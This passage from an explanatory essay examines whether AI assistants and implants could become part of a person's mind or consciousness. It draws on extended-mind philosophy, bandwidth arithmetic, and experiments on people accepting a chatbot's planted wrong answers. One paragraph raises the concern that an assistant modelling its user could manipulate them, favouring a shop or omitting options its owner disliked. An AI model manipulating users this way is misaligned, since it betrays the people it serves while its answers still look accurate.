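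This would take millions of electrodes. The main bridge between the brain's hemispheres has over 200 million fibres, so increasing it by 1% would take two million new connections. Each would need at least two electrodes, one at each end, for a total of at least four million. Casey Harrell speaks with 256. The human cortex has about 16 billion nerve cells, so if inserting each electrode killed four of them, the surgery would destroy about 0.1% of the cortex, which Benson-Tilsen thinks might be too much damage.

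Fewer connections might be enough between brain areas that hardly communicate now. Benson-Tilsen suggests that tens of thousands of connections could link areas used for abstract thought to the visual cortex, which might let a person learn to perceive patterns in their own thinking. But the brain may already have all the long connections it can use, and the person may need better ways of thinking more than extra connections. Electrodes may also be unable to inhibit cells, or to send different signals to different synapses, as natural connections can.

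Benson-Tilsen calls the proposal pure speculation and advises against trying it without much more study. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which compares ways to produce many people who are very good at solving hard problems, states that the numbers in its summary table are made up. The basic proposal also includes no AI. A computer could transform the signals as they pass between areas, but the translation problem would then arise at both ends.

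### A fast narrow link and a slow wide one

People who argue for merging often treat speed as one quantity, but a link's delay and its capacity affect thinking in different ways. The time needed to deliver a message is

*t* = *L* + *S*/*B*,

where *L* is the latency, *S* the size of the message in bits and *B* the bandwidth. Suppose one link has a latency of 20 ms and carries ten bits per second, while another has a latency of two seconds and carries a million.

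| Message | Fast narrow link | Slow wide link |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no (1 bit) | 0.12 s | 2 s |
| One name out of a thousand (10 bits) | 1.02 s | 2 s |
| A 100-word answer (500 bits) | 50 s | 2 s |
| A photograph (8 million bits) | 9 days | 10 s |
| Ten yes-or-no messages, each depending on the last | 1.2 s | 20 s |

The narrow link is faster for messages of up to about 20 bits, or four English words. It would suit steering a cursor, stopping a mistake or recalling a name, and its advantage is greatest when each step depends on the previous result. The wide link would suit work a person can hand over and return to, such as comparing building designs or searching an archive. Its advantage for text is smaller than the table suggests, because the 100 words still take 25 seconds to read.

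A device that worked as closely with the brain as Benson-Tilsen's connections would need low latency and high bandwidth. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cell in the cortex transmits about ten bits per second, so two million connections would carry roughly 20 million bits per second. Nerve fibres take a few milliseconds to carry a signal between the brain's hemispheres. Light in an optical fibre takes about ten milliseconds to reach a computer 1,000 kilometres away and return, not counting the time the computer needs to do its work. An AI system this closely connected to the brain would probably have to run in or near the person's head.

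Many tasks need far less, because both sides already know most of what matters. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index in a codebook that speaker and listener share. Tetris has only seven shapes, with at most four orientations each, so a player's implant could identify any piece and its orientation from less than five bits. If the player imagined an unfamiliar sculpture, the implant would have to receive the sculpture's shape before rotating it. Similarly, an assistant that had worked with Ruth for years might know what she meant by "the usual chart", while a new one would need a paragraph of explanation.

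## What besides speed makes an AI part of someone's thinking?

How well a device is adapted to its user can matter as much as its speed, as when the assistant correctly interprets Ruth's phrase "the usual chart". *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) describes eight ways a tool can be closely joined to a person, and speed is only part of one of them.

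Heersmink relies on the philosopher John Sutton's complementarity principle rather than on parity. Under this principle, an outside part of a thinking system can be quite unlike anything in the brain, and the difference is often the reason for using it. Entries in a notebook stay the same for years, whereas memories blend together and change. This weakens Rupert's objection that Otto's notebook works differently from Inga's memory. But Heersmink doesn't use the principle as a rule for deciding when a tool counts as part of a mind, because many things complement the brain and such a rule would invite cognitive bloat. The eight dimensions are matters of degree. A tool that scores high on all of them is clearly part of an extended system and one that scores low on all of them is clearly an aid, but many tools fall somewhere in between.

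### Eight ways of being closely joined

Information can flow between a person and an object in one direction, in both directions, or reciprocally. Drivers get information from a road sign but can't alter it. A shopping list works in both directions, since the shopper writes it and later reads it back unchanged. Drafting an essay is reciprocal, because each sentence on the page affects what the writer adds next. Heersmink considers this the closest of the three relationships. Bandwidth is also part of information flow, and it depends partly on the user, since an experienced walker takes in a map faster than a beginner does.

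Reliability is whether the tool is there when its user needs it, and durability is how long and how often they use it. A diary on a phone can't be read when the battery runs out, but an online copy can still be read if someone steals the phone. People use a shopping list once, while Otto uses his notebook for years.

Trust is explicit when someone considers whether information is true and decides that it is, and implicit when they accept it without considering the question. Transparency in use means that operating the tool takes little attention. It is separate from ease of interpretation, since a technician may operate a brain scanner with little attention and still be unable to read the scan.

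The last two dimensions concern how the tool and its user change. Personalisation is how far the user has adapted the tool, for example by underlining a book. Transformation is how far using the tool changes the user's brain or skills. Transformation doesn't always bring the two closer, because someone who has used a map of a city for long enough may no longer need it.

The table shows how four devices score on each dimension. Heersmink discusses Otto's notebook under most of these headings. The other scores are rough judgements based on what such devices can do.

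| Dimension | Otto's notebook | General chatbot | Assistant with memory | Speech implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Two-way | Reciprocal, within one conversation | Reciprocal, over months | Mostly outward |
| Reliability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Durability | High | Medium | High | High |
| Trust | High, implicit | Varies by user | High for stored facts, varies for new answers | Medium, as users correct it |
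| Transparency in use | High | Medium | Medium to high | Medium, rising with practice |
| Ease of interpretation | High | High | High | High |
| Personalisation | High | Low | High | High |
| Transformation of the user | High | Uncertain | Uncertain | Some, through learning to control it |

The assistant with memory scores higher than the general chatbot mainly because it lasts and adapts. The speech implant scores about as high as the assistant but contributes much less to its user's thinking, because it decodes words the user has already chosen. The dimensions therefore measure how closely a device is joined to a person, not whether it does any thinking. Adams and Aizawa could accept every score in the table and still deny that any of these devices is part of a mind.

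The scores also can't simply be added up. The philosopher Robert Clowes suggested that trust and transparency matter most for external memory, but Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions, because a ranking would encourage people to ignore the ones at the bottom. That is reasonable for describing devices, but it leaves open whether a device counts as part of someone's thinking if it scores high on seven dimensions but nobody trusts it.

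### When the suggestion becomes the intention

Most of Heersmink's examples are things that stay as their users left them, whereas a chatbot produces sentences its user has never thought of. Clark's 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, treats this as a new example of an old human habit of building thinking systems out of brains and tools. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think the usual ideas about extended minds no longer fit generative AI.

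Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine someone at a conference giving an opinion of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. "He is very inspiring, but his writing is too …", the speaker begins, and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker gratefully repeats it. The speaker held this opinion, but the colleague supplied the word that completed it. When an AI system plays the colleague's part, it supplies part of what the person goes on to intend, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this process midtended cognition. They place it between intended creation, which the person directs from within, and extended cognition.

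They gave ChatGPT the start of the sentence, and it suggested "dense and abstract for some readers". A model adapted to the speaker's own emails and papers might have suggested "abstruse". They place this kind of help between a conversation, in which people exchange whole remarks, and the processes inside a brain, which a person can't observe. A tool that completes a programmer's line of code fits this description better than a chatbot that returns a whole essay.

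The example works because the speaker recognises the word as the right one. But people may accept a word that is merely good enough. If the colleague had said "pretentious", the speaker might have agreed just as readily and left with a harsher opinion. Ruth's earpiece can supply the man's correct name, but an unfinished opinion may have no correct ending, so it can be hard to tell whether a suggestion has expressed the opinion or created it. An experimenter could test this by offering different people different endings and counting how often they refuse one.

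Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also question whether ease of use shows that a tool is closely integrated. With a hammer or a notebook, smooth use suggests that the tool is doing what its user wants. They contrast this with an imagined smart racket that predicts a player's strokes and adjusts them. The player may feel completely absorbed in the game while the racket controls part of each shot, much as the computer helped steer the dot in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A high score for transparency in use is therefore weaker evidence of integration for an AI system than for a notebook.

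In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask the reverse question, whether a language model can have an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy by consulting 58 of his publications, almost a million words. When someone asks a question, a program finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. The passages are to the model roughly what the notebook is to Otto. Even so, Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. If they are right, a system's answers can depend on an outside store without that store being part of the system.

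### What happens without the AI?

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) define a cognitive extender as something outside a person that is coupled to them and improves their thinking. If it is removed, the person loses all of that improvement or ends up thinking worse than before they had it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish extending a person's thinking from outsourcing, in which a system does the whole job, and from internalising, in which the person learns to do it unaided.

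Translation can involve outsourcing, internalisation or extension. Someone who sends a novel to a translation program and accepts the result has outsourced the work. Someone who studies the result and picks up elegant turns of phrase has internalised some of it. An extended translator works through the text with the program, knows where it tends to fail, and produces a better translation than either could alone.

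Suppose a translator scores 60 out of 100 without the program and 85 with it. A year later, researchers take the program away. If the translator's score falls to 60, the whole benefit has gone, as the definition requires. A score of 75 would mean that the translator had learned something from the program. A score of 50 would mean that the translator's own skill had declined, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call atrophy. The program would still count as an extender then, so meeting the definition doesn't show that using the program is good for the person.

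The removal test also can't separate extension from outsourcing. Someone who can't read Japanese loses the whole benefit of a translation service when it closes, even if they had little to do with the translating. Only the requirement of close coupling excludes this case, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the line is sometimes blurry. The test works well for distinguishing extension from learning.

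Many critics worry that AI does people's thinking for them instead of becoming part of it. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised experiment in which students wrote essays with help from either ChatGPT or a human expert. The essays were about equally good, but the students with ChatGPT planned and checked their own thinking less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". Other research has found small to medium gains in higher-order thinking when people use AI to compare options or get repeated feedback.

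A defender of the extended mind could answer that the ChatGPT students' planning and checking had only moved from their heads to the machine, but would have to show that student and chatbot together still did both. If neither checks an argument, the checking has stopped, and nothing has been extended. A good essay alone doesn't show that the planning and checking took place.

One could also stop asking whose mind the chatbot belongs to. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes theories of distributed cognition, which study how people and tools share the work of a task, from the extended mind, which concerns what belongs to one person. In the distributed view, a student and a chatbot may make a good team without the chatbot being part of the student. This view fits many uses of AI well, but it doesn't address what the student can do, which a teacher may want to know.

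Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that AI can become part of a person and can also harm that person's thinking. They observe that earlier tools took over particular jobs such as storing or calculating, while generative AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends. They worry most about what they call unstructured delegation, in which people hand over such judgements without deciding which to keep. They want designers to make AI systems give reasons, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

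### Putting numbers on integration

In *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, Zhao (2026) tries to replace these judgements with measurements. Zhao argues that an AI system stops being a model of a person's thinking and becomes part of it when it meets three criteria.

- Adaptation in both directions. The AI learns how this particular user makes decisions, and the user's thinking comes to depend on this particular AI, so that losing it does more harm than switching between two equivalent tools. Each must keep adapting to the other for at least six months.
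- Functional equivalence. Judges can't tell the AI's output from the user's own, it copes with new situations about as consistently as the user does, and its internal organisation matches the user's, for example in which options it treats as similar.
- Causal coupling. Changing the AI's state changes what this user thinks or decides, and does so differently from how it would affect other people.

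Progress towards equivalence gets a score,

*E* = Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is how well the AI performs one of the person's cognitive functions, *h*ᵢ is how well the person performed it at the outset, and *w*ᵢ is how much that function matters in their daily life. Zhao counts a system as a tool if *E* is below 0.2 and as a component of the person's thinking from 0.2 upwards. From 0.5, it can stand in for the person in at least one area.

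No experiment supports these cut-offs. Zhao places programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot in the band that starts at 0.2, but reports no measurements of *E* for any product. The six-month minimum is also a proposal. Zhao cites evidence that programmers reorganise their work around Copilot, and an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved towards its opinions. But as Zhao acknowledges, neither study measured all the conditions for adaptation together, and people might move towards a model's opinions simply because they saw those first.

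The cut-offs also give odd results. Suppose planning makes up a quarter of what matters in Ruth's mental life, and her assistant plans 80% as well as she does but can do nothing else for her. Then *E* is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the assistant barely counts as part of her thinking. If planning makes up only a tenth, *E* is 0.08 and the same assistant counts as a tool. If division is 1% of Diva's mental life, *E* for her circuit is at most 0.01, yet even Adams and Aizawa accept that the circuit takes part in her thinking. Otto's notebook is in Zhao's lowest category, storage only. A single score for the whole person seems the wrong way to measure whether a device is part of one particular process.

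Requiring functional equivalence also has the strange result that an earpiece would be a better candidate if it forgot names as often as Ruth does. Heersmink's approach avoids this because it allows a tool to be valuable for doing what its user can't. Equivalence matters for an AI that acts in someone's place, such as one that answers their email, but much less for one that helps them think.

Zhao discusses the objection that even a perfect model of a person is only a model, just as a perfect weather forecast is not weather. The reply is that a forecast doesn't affect the atmosphere, whereas an assistant changes the thinking it predicts. If an assistant meets all three criteria, Zhao argues, critics must name some observable feature it still lacks. But a long-married couple might come close to meeting the criteria while still having two minds.

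Measuring what happens when someone loses a particular AI is still useful, and it improves on the removal test. Researchers could give a few hundred people assistants that remember them, wait six months, and then secretly swap memories between some of the assistants. If people did worse with someone else's assistant than with a new one that had no memories, the damage would come from a mismatch with the individual. Zhao would also compare how well the person performs with the assistant to how well they originally performed alone. If the pair does at least as well, the ability has moved, but if both the pair and the person alone get worse at new problems, the ability has been lost.

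### Otto's notebook doesn't get updates

Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote it and believes nobody has altered it. Heersmink describes an Australian advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home adds treats to it. The parent trusts the list as much as a paper one, even though the child has changed it. People also trust timetables and dictionaries they didn't write, because many others rely on them and the publishers are known. Neither reason applies well to a chatbot's answer, which may be new and which nobody else may ever read.

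Even an assistant that only stores its user's own decisions can change them when it records them. If Ruth mentions that she will probably go to Lisbon in May, the assistant may record that she is going. She never endorsed that stronger statement, though the note looks like something she said.

The model itself can also change overnight. Suppose Ruth's assistant is wrong 2% of the time. Checking an answer takes 20 seconds, and a mistake that she misses costs her ten minutes. If *p* is the chance of a mistake, *R* the time it costs and *c* the time a check takes, checking saves time on average only when

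*pR* > *c*.

With these numbers, the break-even error rate is 20/600, or about 3.3%. At 2%, she loses an average of 12 seconds per unchecked answer, so she is right not to check. If an update then raises the error rate to 5%, the average loss rises to 30 seconds, and she should check everything. But if she asks 50 questions a week, mistakes have risen only from one to 2.5 a week. She might not notice for months, especially since she has stopped checking.

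Other people's aims are harder to allow for than random errors. Nobody earns money from what Otto reads in his notebook, but Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies may design AI extenders that make people more dependent faster than they make them more capable. They also warn that a system that models its user closely enough to help is well equipped to manipulate them. Measuring the system's error rate would not reveal this, because an assistant could give only true answers and still favour one shop, or leave out an option that the company that owns it disliked.

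### Following the machine into error

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people accept an AI's mistakes. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny, and distinguish this from offloading, where someone delegates part of a task but still uses their own judgement.

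Their experiments used seven puzzles of a type that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

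In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If having the chatbot available made no difference unless people opened it, opening it raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 points when the chatbot was wrong.

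In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who had used the chatbot at least twice answered correctly 71.3% of the time when the chatbot was right and 12.1% of the time when it was wrong. A fast, accurate assistant could therefore more than make up for the lack of time, but people who chose to use the chatbot often may have differed from the others in other ways.

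The third experiment had 450 participants. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without the rewards and feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

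Shaw and Nave's experiments had 1,372 participants in total. When participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave classified 73.2% of the cases as surrender. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

The 73.2% probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave counted anyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer, but puzzles of this type tempt people to give that answer anyway. More than half of the answers were wrong even without a chatbot. Some people may have thought of ten cents themselves and then used the chatbot to confirm it. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because the study randomized who had a chatbot and when it was wrong.

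Participants also had some reason to trust the chatbot, since they didn't know it had been instructed to make mistakes. Even though it was wrong about half the time, people who had it in the first experiment averaged about 51% correct, slightly better than those working alone. Seven puzzles with a chatbot available do show that people often fail to catch a mistake they could have caught. They can't establish that System 3 is now as influential as intuition and deliberation, which is how Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research.

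### Is automatic trust a condition or a fault?

Clark argues that a resource can be part of someone's mind only if they trust it more or less automatically. Shaw and Nave's participants came close to trusting a chatbot this way, and they did worse at the puzzles as a result whenever it was wrong. The trust that Clark requires for integration therefore also seems to be a failure of judgement.

An AI system can be part of someone's mind and still be wrong. Twin Otto's notebook, for example, is part of his mind even though it contains the wrong address. People also trust their own memories automatically, and those are often mistaken, so if a source had to be infallible to count, nobody's memory would be part of their mind.

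People don't accept everything they seem to remember. If Inga suddenly seemed to remember that the Museum of Modern Art was in Paris, she would hesitate, because this conflicts with other things she knows. She trusts her memory automatically, without checking every memory, but she can withdraw that trust. Trust that can be withdrawn in this way seems a better condition for AI than trust alone, because someone who accepts an AI's answers whatever else they know is treating them more like orders than like memories.

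This kind of trust has to be learned. The extended translator in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's example knows where the program fails, so she might check its idioms but not its plurals. After enough practice, she could do this with little conscious effort. She would then score high for both trust and transparency in use, and would still catch most of the program's mistakes. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that feedback helps people develop this skill, but the experiment combined feedback with payment, and either may have caused the improvement. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

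Learning when to doubt an AI system is harder than learning when to doubt a notebook or a colleague. Inga can often catch a false memory because it clashes with something else she knows or feels uncertain. A language model can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and the user may know nothing that contradicts it. An update may also change where the model makes mistakes, so that the user's habits for catching them stop working. Being able to withdraw trust may be of little use if nothing prompts the user to do so.

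### Whose knowledge is it?

People can also be wrong about where their knowledge is. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked some people to look up explanations of everyday things on the internet, such as how a zip works. The researchers then asked everyone to rate how well they could explain unrelated subjects without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher than those who had not, even though they had not looked up anything about these subjects. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for knowledge of their own.

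A believer in the extended mind might reply that the searchers made no mistake, because the internet had become part of their minds. That would work if the question had been what they could explain with a phone, but it was what they could explain without one. The extended mind may change what counts as a person's knowledge, but it doesn't change what they can do without the device.

Shaw and Nave found a related effect with AI. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Their confidence was about 12 points higher, but their accuracy was only about five points higher. Their confidence did not fall reliably when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. But they were rating answers they had given with its help, so the result doesn't show that they thought they could have solved the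 puzzles alone. To find that out, researchers would have to take the chatbot away, ask people to predict their scores on new puzzles, and then test them.

Gutoreva and colleagues connect mistakes of this kind to source monitoring, the processes people use to remember where information came from. A search engine lists pages by different authors, so a reader may remember that a claim came from a newspaper or a friend's blog. A chatbot can merge many sources into one answer in one voice, which leaves fewer clues about where each claim came from. Midtended cognition would leave even fewer, because the person finishes the thought and speaks the words.

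This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to become part of their thinking, because the more its suggestions feel like the user's own ideas, the less likely the user is to remember which ideas to doubt after learning that the system was faulty. If Otto discovers that someone has tampered with his notebook, he can stop relying on everything in it. Ruth could delete a faulty assistant, but she would keep the opinions it had helped her form, and she might not be able to tell which ones they were.

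## Could an AI component be part of conscious experience?

An AI system may help Ruth form an opinion that later comes to her as a conscious thought, but that does not make the system part of what makes her conscious. Clark distinguishes what an experience is about from the machinery that produces it. A toothache seems to be in the tooth, but the machinery that produces the pain may be entirely in the brain. Similarly, Ruth could think about her AI assistant all day without any of it being part of the machinery that produces her thoughts.

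Consciousness also has two senses here. Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, explains that information is access-conscious if a person can use it flexibly in reasoning, speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like, such as the taste of coffee. A device could fairly easily help to make information access-conscious, because that depends only on how the person can use the information. Most of the dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which is harder to extend because many philosophers doubt that any account of what a system does could explain the taste of coffee.

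### Is the body too slow?

Some philosophers think the physical basis of experience already extends beyond the brain. Alva Noë suggests that the only biologically possible way to produce the flavour of a sip of wine may be to roll the wine over the tongue. If so, the wine, the tongue and the rolling would all be part of the physical basis of the flavour.

Clark replies that controlling a process does not make something part of its machinery, much as Adams and Aizawa had argued against him. A transmitter controls every change in a television's picture, but it is not part of the machinery inside the set. Facchin and Negro, in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, add that arguments like Noë's lead to "phenomenal bloat", the counterpart of cognitive bloat for consciousness.

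Clark argues that vivid dreams show only that some experiences need nothing outside the brain. He also rejects the thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a vat. The brain would have normal experiences only if the vat did everything that the body and the world usually do, so the experiment can't show that their contribution is unimportant. He needed another reason to confine conscious experience to the nervous system.

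Chalmers suggested in 2008 that consciousness might need access to information at a very high bandwidth, which people's connection to their surroundings doesn't provide. Clark developed this idea in 2009 with the help of Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist, who had pointed out that bodies have mass, which slows the transfer of information from the brain to the world. The body therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. A wall does the same to music from the next room, making the bass easier to hear than the treble.

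A component's speed matters if the brain needs fast signals to produce an experience. On some theories, groups of nerve cells in different places must fire within a few milliseconds of each other to bind separate pieces of information into one experience. For example, when someone sees a red ball roll past, one group might respond to the colour and another to the motion. Muscles and notebooks are too slow to synchronise with such signals, so they could affect the experience only from outside. Clark concluded that the mechanisms of consciousness are probably all in the brain and the rest of the central nervous system.

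He limited this conclusion to human beings as they were in 2009. In a footnote, he allowed that a fast, broad connection between brain and machine might one day extend the physical basis of consciousness. His argument therefore excludes Ruth's phone and earpiece, but not necessarily a future implant.

### Three replies about speed

Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, argues that speed and bandwidth can't justify the line Clark draws. Light carries information to the eye faster than the brain can process it. People also experience changes around them in roughly real time, so the link from the world to the brain is fast enough to alter consciousness from moment to moment. Vold asks why it isn't also fast enough for something in the world to be part of consciousness.

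This answers the claim about bandwidth well, but the claim about timing less well. Eliasmith was describing signals that leave the brain through the muscles, whereas Vold's example concerns signals coming in. Incoming signals can keep very fine timing. People locate a sound partly by comparing when it reaches each ear, and can detect differences of about 10 microseconds. But a component that exchanges signals with the brain needs a fast round trip. People take about a fifth of a second to start moving their eyes to a new target, and the new image then takes more time to reach the visual cortex. So a page that someone has to look at can't exchange signals with the brain every few milliseconds, however much information the eye receives from it.

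Vold also argues that the parts of a system can work at different speeds, as the parts of a mechanical watch do. The watch keeps time as long as each part does its job at the right moment. The comparison works for a component that contributes only occasionally. But if producing an experience takes a rapid exchange, a slow component can't act at the right moment, so Vold's reply depends on Clark being wrong about the brain's need for precise timing.

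Finally, Vold thinks that the speed test would undermine extended cognition as well. An experienced driver steers quickly without thinking about it, and the unconscious brain processes behind this skill may need as much speed and bandwidth as conscious ones. Clark had replied to a similar worry by pointing to standing beliefs, which don't have to be rebuilt from moment to moment. This reply supports treating Otto's belief about the museum as extended, but it gives less support in the case of the Tetris player, who turns a shape with a button in a fraction of a second. Telakivi (2020), in *Extending the Extended Mind*, likewise argues that if the body's slowness keeps experience in the head, it should keep this kind of active thinking there too.

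Clark could answer that active thinking doesn't need millisecond timing. He holds that slow hand gestures can combine with much faster brain processes to solve a problem, while the accompanying conscious experience depends only on the brain. He then has to explain why experience is different. Vold and Telakivi both note that Clark once put Adams and Aizawa in the same position, where they needed a principled reason for keeping something inside the head. Clark's reason is the brain's precise timing, which experimenters can investigate.

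### Does consciousness depend on synchrony?

Clark's main evidence is a 2003 review by the neuroscientist Wolf Singer, which reports that cells far apart in the cortex can synchronise with millisecond precision. This doesn't show that experience depends on such synchrony. Clark suggests an alternative, that synchrony goes with attention, which lets information become conscious. He cites two papers from *Nature* here, *Neural synchrony does not represent texture segregation* and *Neural synchrony does not correlate with motion coherence in cortical area MT*, whose titles count against the idea that synchrony binds features together.

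The idea has lost support. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that synchronised rhythms of about 40 cycles a second might underlie consciousness, but by 2003 they no longer thought that such rhythms were sufficient for it. Researchers have also recorded strong rhythms of this kind during anaesthesia and seizures. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that tests rival theories of consciousness, published an experiment in *Nature* with 256 participants. One theory had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the consortium did not find this lasting synchrony.

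Synchrony may still help brain areas communicate, and the Cogitate result counts against only one prediction about particular areas. But Clark's argument depends on millisecond synchrony being required for consciousness, which most theories of consciousness no longer take for granted.

Experiences form much more slowly. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) says that a sensory experience takes 100 to 200 ms to develop fully. A component that responded within 50 ms might therefore contribute before the experience was complete. Clark could reply that a slow process can consist of many fast steps, as a one-minute piece of music can consist of hundreds of notes.

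Even if synchrony were necessary, a steady delay would matter more than a short one for an implant that had to join a rhythm, so there would be no simple limit on latency. A rhythm of 40 cycles a second repeats every 25 ms, so a signal that always arrived 25 ms late would be back in step with it. A signal with the same average delay would not stay in step if the delay varied between 15 and 35 ms.

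### From bandwidth to direct availability

Chalmers later agreed with Vold that bandwidth was the wrong explanation. Vision carries a lot of information, and although attention limits how much of it a person can use, attention also limits the use of information already in the brain. Chalmers replaced bandwidth with direct availability, which rules out anything a person has to perceive first.

For Ruth to use a name on a screen, signals have to travel from the screen to her eye, from her eye to her visual cortex, and from there to the parts of her brain that control what she says and does. Information already in her brain needs only part of the last stage. No improvement to the screen would remove the earlier stages.

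A difference in how beliefs and experiences guide action would explain why beliefs might extend beyond the head while experiences don't. Chalmers thinks a standing belief guides action in two steps. The information becomes conscious, and then the person acts on it. Otto can complete the first step by reading his notebook. Information that is already conscious has to be available to control action in a single step, without being looked up first.

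Vold had considered a version of this proposal and objected that glasses give access to the world as directly as the eyes do. Chalmers replies that the relevant comparison is instead between the brain's access to information inside it and its access to information in the world, with or without glasses.

Telakivi can't see how "direct" differs from "fast", and objects that Chalmers doesn't specify what "direct" means. But an implant could be slow and still direct, if it took two seconds to make a name available to Ruth without her perceiving anything. Even the fastest possible screen would be indirect, because she would still have to read the name. The objection is stronger if it concerns where directness ends, since signals within the brain also pass through many stages. Chalmers doesn't regard his argument as conclusive, and allows that someone could deny that consciousness needs direct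 availability.

A technology that helps some blind people is a harder case for Clark. A camera's images control a grid of small stimulators on the user's back or tongue. With practice, users report that the tingling fades and that they experience something more like vision, and they duck when a ball comes towards them. They have to control the camera themselves to learn this. Telakivi counts the device as part of the physical basis of these experiences. Clark answers that practice may have changed the users' brains so that brain activity alone is enough to produce the experience, and Wheeler doesn't find the argument for including the device decisive. An AI system that turned scenes into touch might also come to feel like a new sense, but that feeling wouldn't settle whether the system was part of the experience's physical basis.

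### An implant that passes the test

Vold's own example, the iCog, is a device that Chalmers accepts. Someone's brain is deteriorating, and surgeons replace the failing cells with silicon chips that do the same work. They decide the chips are safer outside the skull, so they put them in a small device worn on the ear and wire it to the healthy cells. The iCog resembles Diva's circuit, except that it takes over processes on which consciousness depends. In a second version, the device contains living nerve cells connected to the brain by a long natural fibre. Nobody could then exclude it for being made of the wrong material or being too slow, so the only remaining difference would be its location.

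Like Diva's circuit, the iCog is a replacement, so it gives less reason to think that an AI system could be part of Ruth's conscious experience if it brought her facts she had never learned. Also, much of what her brain does is unconscious. When she tries to think of a word, she becomes aware of the word but not of the search that found it. An implanted language model could likewise be part of an unconscious search. If it made the name "Martin" directly available to her, the name could become part of her experience, but that alone would not make the billions of calculations that produced it conscious.

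### What would two theories of consciousness say about an attached AI?

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all these systems. In the version that Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed, this happens roughly 300 ms after a person sees something.

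An implanted AI could play either of two roles in such a system. It might be one more specialised system, sending a name into Ruth's workspace so that she could say it, remember it or plan around it. The name would then be conscious, but not the AI that supplied it. Or the AI might receive whatever entered her workspace and help determine what entered next. The case for counting it as part of the machinery of her consciousness would then be much stronger. Because only a little information is conscious at any moment, this role might depend less on very high bandwidth than on connections to enough parts of the brain. A chatbot on a screen has neither role, because its words reach her workspace only after she has seen them.

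According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates, which means that its parts have to affect one another. Tononi compares a person with a digital camera that has a million light sensors. If each sensor is either on or off, the camera holds a million bits, but nobody thinks it is conscious. The sensors don't affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces wouldn't change what they record. On this theory, a link could therefore have a very high bandwidth and contribute nothing to consciousness.

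To measure integration, Tononi divides a system into two parts, *A* and *B*, and adds up their effects on each other:

EI(*A* ⇄ *B*) = EI(*A* → *B*) + EI(*B* → *A*).

Effective information, or EI(*A* → *B*), measures in bits how much *A* determines what *B* does when *A* is given every possible output at random. One calculates it for every way of dividing the system in two, to find the weakest link between the parts after allowing for their size. The EI at that link is the system's Φ (phi). A system is a "complex", and so a subject of experience, if its Φ is above zero and it is not contained in a larger system with a higher Φ. Anything outside a complex adds nothing to its experience, even if the two constantly exchange signals.

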